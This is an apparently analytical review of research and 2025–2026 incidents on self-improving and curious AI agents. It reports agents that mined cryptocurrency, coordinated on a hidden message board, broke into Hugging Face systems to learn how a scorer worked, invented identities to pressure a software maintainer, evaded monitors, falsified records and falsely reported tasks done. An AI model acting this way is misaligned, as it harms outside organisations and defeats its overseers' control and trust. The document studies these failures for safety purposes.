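Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended systems create a distinct class of risk. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a fixed reward, so observers can expect it to favour behaviour that scores highly, whereas an open-ended system has no stabilising goal. Small early differences can also grow into large ones, so investigators may be unable to recreate the conditions in which something went wrong. These are good reasons to test open-ended systems differently, but they give weaker support to the idea of a separate class. Sheth and colleagues place AI systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and they expect partly adaptive agents to show milder forms of several of the same risks. A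 curiosity-driven agent falls somewhere in the middle, because its reward formula is fixed but the places that earn a reward keep changing.

### Can speed, novelty and safety all increase?

Sheth and colleagues also propose a trilemma in which improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces outputs, and novelty is how original those outputs are.

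One example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building personal AI agents. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a shared library of over 5,400 skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities). A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. Safety work may have fallen behind the library's growth, but without a slower-growing library for comparison, these figures do not show that rapid growth caused the vulnerabilities.

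A simple calculation suggests that the trilemma holds when the capacity for checking is fixed. Suppose a reviewer works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to check a new skill. The reviewer can check 20 skills a week, so if developers submit 40, half go unchecked unless they resemble old skills closely enough to be checked in an hour each. Both speed and novelty therefore take up the reviewer's time. But a second reviewer, or a scanner that halves the work, would allow 40 equally novel skills a week with no loss of safety. Sheth and colleagues do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, but their practical advice does not depend on such a proof. They want developers to state how they balance the three aims, and to accept more risk in art or games than in drug discovery.

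Some researchers expect groups of agents to learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in controlled settings may break down over long periods or under looser constraints, and that group dynamics can amplify failures. Other researchers value open-ended methods as a safety tool because they can generate varied attacks for testing other models. Sheth and colleagues agree, but warn that the same creativity can lead to failures beyond anything testers have examined.

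Sceptics doubt that anyone can enforce limits on an open-ended system, or worry that too much caution would delay useful science. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development. This is milder than their opening call to deal with the risks before further development.

### Experiments on misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. They looked for harmful, unintended changes, which they called misevolution, in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out steps).

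Their tests of the model included Absolute Zero, a system that invents its own learning tasks. A single language model alternates between proposing coding problems and solving them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. The language model earns reward for correct solutions and for proposing problems it can learn from. The second reward is close to the learning-progress form of curiosity, except that the language model learns from problems it has made up rather than from exploring an environment.

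After this training, all four Absolute Zero models responded safely to a smaller share of harmful requests. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks matched to its current ability. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing links it had previously avoided.

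These results show that safety can decline even when the training data contain nothing explicitly harmful, but not that curiosity was responsible. Comparing Absolute Zero before and after training cannot separate the effect of the reward for proposing problems from the effect of further training in general, and earlier research had found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

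To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had succeeded. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the memory, it refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With the memory, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded. The remaining 25% of responses in the second test were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

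The model's weights did not change between the two tests, but its prompt changed considerably. The first prompt called the model a helpful coding assistant and gave the request. The second also contained the stored strategies and memories, and advice to use them for the current task. The drop in refusals may therefore come from the content of the memories, the advice to use them, or simply the large amount of text about finishing coding tasks. Yu and colleagues' study of retrieval leaves a similar uncertainty.

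Another memory test covered 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the model received a new query and six records of earlier successes and failures. Leading models often copied whatever had earned good ratings before, even when it was plainly wrong for the new case. For example, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Across the seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from zero without the records to 71.8% with them. But Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so the test measured how easily past examples mislead a model, not whether an agent would collect misleading examples by itself.

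Shao and colleagues addressed this gap with a simulated customer-service agent that built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until around round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. A few rounds earlier, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The simulation shows that a single event can change an agent's behaviour, although the ratings may have made this easier. The published instructions for the simulated customer who gives ratings are for the sale of a drone, and they reserve high scores for an agent that lies about it. If the refund simulation used similar instructions, the agent was learning from a customer designed to reward bad conduct.

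### Tools and workflows

An agent can also carry a mistake forward in a tool it has made. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second was similar but involved a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% to 76%.

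Only about half of these failures came from a flaw in the saved tool. In the rest, the tool worked as intended, but the agent used it without the necessary checks. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where ages and postal codes could still identify patients. A test on customer data would not have found this problem.

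In the experiments, agents encountered the internet through tools written by other people. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked models to turn each project into a tool. The models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the time. Such low refusal rates are a serious weakness in an agent that downloads code, but the weakness does not depend on learning, since the model judges each project only once.

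The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for better ways to arrange the steps of a task. After 20 rounds of improvement on ordinary programming problems, the agent refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed one.

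Choosing among three responses could be enough to produce such a fall. If each response has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, a system that picks a non-refusal whenever it has one would refuse only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of requests. This is close to the measured 5.6%. The search found this arrangement, but a developer who decided to generate three responses and keep the fullest would probably have caused the same problem.

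The table separates what changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | What changed | Did the weights change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | The model itself | Yes | Safety declined |
| Coding memory | Notes the agent had written | No | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Hand-written records | Text the researchers had written | No | Unsafe responses rose from 0% to 71.8% |
| Simulated customers | A growing record of ratings | No | Sudden decline around round 60 |
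| Tool reuse | Code the agent had saved | No | 65.5% unsafe |
| Downloaded projects | Nothing the agent had learned | No | At most 7.28% refused |
| Workflow search | The order of the steps | No | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The experiments with self-training, coding memory, simulated customers, saved tools and workflow search all count as learning, because in each the agent kept something from its experience. The experiments with hand-written records and downloaded projects instead tested how agents responded to material that other people had supplied.

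### Tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the tests of hand-written records, tool reuse and downloaded projects on 11 newer models. The effects persisted, but this is not an independent check on the methods, because this study and the original both came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and shared some authors and test designs.

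The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in the memory test, averaged over the 11 models. The warning in the last column was a prompt meant to reduce the effect of the records.

| Field | No records | With records | With records and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without records. GPT-5.2 gave none in finance, but in customer service its rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% without records to 100% with them. The effect is common but not inevitable, although each model faced only 40 cases. In sales, the original study found no unsafe responses without records, but ten of the newer models behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without them. This may be partly because Shao and colleagues used both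 a person and a language model to judge the responses, whereas Liu and colleagues relied on a language model.

In the tool tests, the newer models reused a saved tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Liu and colleagues report that both rates were zero before the agents began to evolve. The zero for reuse is not very informative, because the researchers counted a failure only when an agent reused a saved tool, which an agent without saved tools cannot do.

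With a safety reminder, some models accepted far fewer of the downloaded projects they examined. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 95% to 3%. These models could evidently recognise the malicious code but had not looked for it. The reminder hardly affected Kimi K2, which still accepted 87%. It was also less useful for saved tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained at 40% unsafe, and Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 52%, a difference of three cases.

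### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents can edit their own instructions. An OpenClaw agent, for example, can change SOUL.md, the file that stores its core instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to this file. Its owner did not notice the change in behaviour for two weeks. The model's weights could have stayed the same throughout, so a certificate for the model alone would not have covered the change.

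Liu and colleagues studied this kind of self-editing in a 48-hour experiment on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. They gave OpenClaw agents starting instructions with a low, medium or high emphasis on safety. More capable models were more likely to rewrite their instructions in response to what they read, while weaker ones mostly left theirs alone. Agents that started with a high emphasis on safety made far fewer changes. Agents could also save what they learned in notes, logs, skill files or program code, which makes it harder to monitor.

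The researchers then gave four models a rewritten file from an agent that ran on the model MiniMax-M2.1. They tested each model on 30 web pages with hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as reveal a password-like access key. With the rewritten file, the number of successful attacks fell on all four models, from 1 to 0, 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10.

This result goes against the expectation that agents become less safe when they rewrite themselves, and gives some support to the view that they can pick up good habits from one another. But the habits probably depended on what the agents had read. Liu and colleagues found that 34 of the 100 most popular Moltbook posts discussed safety, and they suspect that people had heavily influenced the content. A forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect. The test also used only one rewritten file, which three of the four models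 had not written.

### Repairs and repeated tests

Most of the repairs that Shao and colleagues tried recovered only part of the lost safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, a little over a quarter of what it had lost. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's combining step also recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. Extra safety training for one Absolute Zero model raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

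Removing the change may work better than adding a warning. If an agent's weights have not changed, deleting its memory restores the system that passed the original test, but also erases everything useful it had learned. If the weights have changed, the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier model. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping tested versions to return to, recording every change an agent makes to itself, and testing each change before it takes effect.

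How often to test depends on how safety declines. Regular tests suit a gradual decline like Absolute Zero's, because developers can stop the training when safety approaches a limit. They suit a sudden change like the refund agent's less well, because the agent could mishandle several rounds of customers before the next test. Testing each new memory before the agent uses it would avoid this delay, but the testers would need to foresee what the agent might infer from it. One generous refund with a high rating looks harmless in a log and causes trouble only when the agent applies the same rule to other customers.

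## What have AI agents done on real networks without permission?

In most of the experiments on misevolution, researchers set up the hazards themselves and no outsider could be harmed. Since late 2025, AI developers and testers have also reported agents that acted on real networks without permission. These agents mined cryptocurrency, broke into a company's servers and tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. The published accounts mention no curiosity reward, so the cases are mainly relevant to randomness during training and instrumental information-seeking, the other two causes of exploration.

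### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open-source language model for programming and other multi-step computer work. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, with the agent running code in sandboxes. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

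The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. In one episode, the agent opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone there control the machine. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them. In response, the developers created training examples in which an agent encounters a hidden security problem and handles it safely.

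The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but don't identify a goal it served. Money and computing power help with many goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. However, a coding agent has no obvious way to spend cryptocurrency before its episode ends, and mining uses up computing power. A more mundane explanation is that the model reproduced a sequence of commands it had learned from text about attacks on servers. The developers did not publish the agent's reasoning in these episodes or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

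### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to training runs in May.

On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent kept looking for another way to get the documents. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared internal service, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, some of them had used it to reach the internet.

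OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then replaced the service, which erased the messages. It also dealt with the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

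In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and got online again.

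Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 parts of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained credentials for its production systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In the process, they used accounts and systems belonging to customers of other companies.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It reported the attack to law enforcement and then disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models were behind the breach.

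### What the agents were looking for

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning as they worked. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

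Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task by working out the flags directly. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this program, although OpenAI ran no such check.

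As part of this effort, they went to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by stealing answers. OpenAI says in its own report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's reading fits the transcripts better, because a stolen solution would have been little use to an agent that had already concluded its task had no solution. In both accounts, the agents sought the information to get a better score.

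Two of METR's examples support this. One agent had thought of a way to send the others information about the scorer just after it submitted its own answer. When its turn came, it estimated that the attempt had a sizeable chance of spoiling its result and little chance of improving it, so it deleted the script. Another agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, sent some of them to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym software. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest. A novelty bonus would have given both agents a reason to continue, since most of what they could have learned was still new to them. (The coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

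Other agents gave up their own chances of success to obtain information for the group. This looks more like valuing knowledge for its own sake, but METR attributes such choices to a general inclination to help other agents and a belief that the shared research would be useful. One agent ended its run with a very large budget left, after others had pressed it to do so and it had concluded that it would probably fail.

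METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. That claim went further than the account of Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

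### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social network, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent searched its surroundings widely, gained full control of the machine, changed the time from there and also earned a reward.

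This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. That model had also been in training while the first message board and its route to the internet were available. OpenAI's findings therefore support the idea that an unplanned action can become a habit once it earns a reward. They don't prove it, because the model also became more capable during training, and a more capable model would find more ways out even if it tried no harder.

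Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of those discussed. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

### Tests with the internet switched on

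The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in an evaluation where it had deliberately given agents internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

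In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found these messages and reused its accounts. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

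The agents could reach the internet without escaping from anything, because AISI had allowed access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules. The error is only part of the explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even though they had all the instructions they needed.

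Model choice also seems to have mattered. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, though, because one agent was responsible for most of the actions and others built on what it had left. AISI also does not say in its summary how the faulty instructions were spread across the models.

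A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

A milder case at OpenAI involved conflicting instructions. OpenAI had an internal model compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest rules called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub, as the contest rules required.

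### Government websites and the pauses in training

In September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data but obtained only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they collected public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

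According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Investigators found no patient records among the files.

OpenAI has paused work on its newest models twice. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one at a time. It also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, a pause that lasted two weeks according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack and added security controls that increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. Anthropic (2026) announced in *Improving our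 alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but OpenAI describes an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.) *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the model was in a training run and had sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models.

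OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. It announced this three weeks later in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and quoted at length in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new defences. OpenAI says in the statement that these agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired the flaws they had used, and says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

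METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

### Personal agents with lasting memory

In the incidents described so far, developers or testers were running the agents, or OpenAI has said too little to tell who was. People who run agents on their own accounts have also had trouble, usually with simpler causes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to ask before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox, but her real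 inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did.

This is a clear example of good behaviour in a bounded setting failing to carry over. The agent lost a limit on its actions, but its model had not changed and it had not explored anything.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents more systematically. The researchers gave them lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, some in good faith and some trying to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some told their owners they had finished a task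 when they had not. The cases show how such agents can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because some participants set out to mislead the agents.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, "learning" means training was changing the model's weights at the time. The third column shows only whether anyone has reported a curiosity reward in connection with the incident.

| Case | Learning? | Curiosity reward reported? | Network access intended? | Useful for the task? | Who was affected |
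|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes | No | No | No | Its developers |
| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | Yes | No | In some runs | Yes, if it had worked | OpenAI and some Hugging Face users |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | No | No | The agents thought so | Hugging Face and users of other services |
| AISI's tests | No | No | Yes | The agents thought so | A software project and GitHub users |
| Anthropic's tests | No | No | Tests misconfigured | Not clear | Three organisations |
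| NanoGPT speedrun | No | No | Not to GitHub | Yes, by the contest's rules | A public code project |
| US government websites | Not stated | No | Yes | Not clear | Two federal agencies |
| OpenAI run of 20 September | Yes | No | No | Not stated | Operator of an outside chatbot |
| OpenClaw inbox | No | No | Yes | No | The agent's owner |
| *Agents of Chaos* | No, but memory grew | No | Yes | Often not | Owners and other participants |

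The third column is weaker evidence than it looks. A novelty bonus can't be ruled out, because OpenAI had METR leave out some details of the research model's training, and developers have experimented with such bonuses for language models. But the known facts about the Hugging Face attack can be explained without one. Curiosity would not explain why unsolved tasks dominated the message board, since an agent with a solvable task has just as much of the network left to explore.

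Configuration errors explain how several of the agents' openings arose, but not what the agents did with them. ROME could have left its processors alone, and most of the agents in AISI's tests had internet access and didn't attack anyone. Setting an impossible task is a different kind of error, because it affects what an agent tries as well as what it can reach. Based on OpenAI's figures, removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented most of the activity on the message board.

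Exploration during training fits the timing of the ROME incidents and of OpenAI's in May. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so exploration during training cannot explain it directly, but a habit learned in training can. Reward hacking also describes that attack well, since the agents were trying to pass the test without doing the task. It describes the ROME incidents poorly, because nothing suggests that mining raised ROME's score.

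The most plausible account of the Hugging Face attack combines all of these explanations. In that account, training had rewarded the agents for probing their surroundings, broken tasks gave them a reason to probe again, and a weak boundary let them out. They then gathered information because they expected it to help them cheat. None of the explanations fits ROME as well, perhaps only because its developers published much less about it.

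### What the logs leave open

METR inferred the agents' motives mostly from what they wrote, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review them. These reviewing agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified entries, though METR saw only small and obvious tests of this technique.

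METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One way to find out would be to give earlier and later versions of the research model the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the network. OpenAI has encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it, a sensible precaution that rules out this experiment for now. AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed the exercise was fictional.

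It is even harder to estimate how often agents do such things. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a public list of incidents kept by Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents. On 30 October the list had 59 entries, from July 2025 to September 2026. Only 24% fully disclosed the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. By then, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One incident can affect many organisations, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but a public list probably misses many incidents.

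The list also lags behind events, with a median of 70 days between the start of an incident and its disclosure. If that delay is typical, more than half of the incidents that began after 21 August and that companies will eventually disclose were still missing from the list on 30 October.

The known cases probably also overrepresent conspicuous attacks compared with ordinary snooping, because an agent that quietly reads a file it should not have opened may set off no alarm. A firewall alerted ROME's developers to its behaviour, and unusual traffic alerted AISI. OpenAI missed the significance of the message board until after outsiders had been harmed.

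Even with complete records, the answer would depend on whether one counts incidents or agents, and on which agents one includes. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share that attacked was below 4% if there were at least 20,000. The share was over 90% among agents that had already spent four hours on the message board. Neither figure applies to ordinary customers' use. OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, but no outside group has published a check of that figure.

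## Would a curious AI protect people or endanger them?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for information because they expected it to raise their scores. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would be safe for humanity. His critics think it could be very dangerous. Both sides are mainly arguing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Nobody has built such an AI, so present systems provide only indirect evidence.

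### Musk's argument

Musk presented the idea in July 2023 in a live audio discussion on Twitter. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting put together. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

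1. Developers can give a superintelligent AI curiosity as its lasting goal.
2. An AI with that goal values whatever is interesting.
3. Humanity is more interesting than anything the AI could put in its place.
4. An AI that finds humanity interesting will keep people alive and let them live well.

Musk himself compared humanity only with its absence. The list makes a stronger comparison because its conclusion depends on it. An AI that cleared people away would presumably use the space for something.

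The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's reasons for preferring curiosity to programmed morality. One was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. Musk also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite, like the Nintendo hero Luigi turning into his villainous double, Waluigi. Alexander saw little evidence of such flips in 2023, and added that a curious AI could flip too and might then prefer moon rocks to cities.

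### Later versions

By the time of his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk was basing the argument on xAI's mission to understand the universe. He argued that an AI can do that only if it exists, is intelligent and doesn't delude itself, so it would spread intelligence and seek the truth. It would also want to see how humanity develops, which it couldn't do if it destroyed humanity. Musk called these "only probabilities" and said trying was better than not trying.

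Elon Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control. The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, a reprint of an Economist editorial, reports that he thinks AI may leave everyone powerless in as little as five years. In the interview behind that editorial, according to Cockatoo's transcript, he called truth-seeking and curiosity the most important thing for AI safety and said an AI with both "will foster humanity".

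In October 2026 Elon Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable product of evolution, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expected it to leave people alone, roughly as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked "I hope AI is nice to us" and suggested that people put fewer dystopian AI scenes on the internet. That advice makes sense only if an AI's values depend on what it reads as well as on its curiosity.

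In December he moved further from the original plan. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as wanting to give AI the American values of free thought and action, which he admitted "are not worldwide". Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports his suggestion that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. This resembles empowerment, except that the AI would maximise people's options instead of its own. Such a goal would protect people whether or not they were interesting, but it brings back the question of whose morality to program.

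Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed curiosity rewards in 1991, holds a related but more guarded view. He has said in talks and interviews that curious machines would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least while they didn't fully understand them. He also expects very intelligent machines to be interested mostly in one another, much as people are more interested in other people than in ants.

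### Can developers instil the right kind of curiosity?

Developers can easily add a curiosity term to a reward, but the AI may not end up with the goal they had in mind. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that reinforcement learning rewards actions, and that many different goals would produce the same rewarded actions. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. It might have learned any of these goals:

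- To know the position of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system is the easiest to know completely, so the AI might destroy everything in it.
- To learn about everything that already exists. Future children would only complicate matters, so the AI might stop people from having any.
- To seek whatever is most complex by some mathematical measure. Random noise may count as more complex than people, so the AI might replace people with noise.

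The examples are deliberately extreme, but the last one resembles a small real case, the maze with a television, where curious agents stopped to watch random pictures. The reward formula itself caused that failure, whereas Alexander argues that even a good reward could teach the wrong goal.

The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, also distinguishes between understanding the universe and observing interesting things in the 2026 version. He points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Suppose an AI has 100 bits of uncertainty about a city and can resolve 60 of them by studying it. If its goal is to learn as much as possible, it has a reason to study the city. But if its goal is to minimize its remaining uncertainty, it does better to flatten the city, because studying it would leave 40 bits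 unresolved and flattening it would leave almost nothing to know about what stands there.

Human curiosity is also selective in ways that none of the usual formulas capture. Most people would rather hear why two colleagues have fallen out than learn the melting point of iron. Some critics conclude that teaching an AI human curiosity would be about as hard as teaching it human values.

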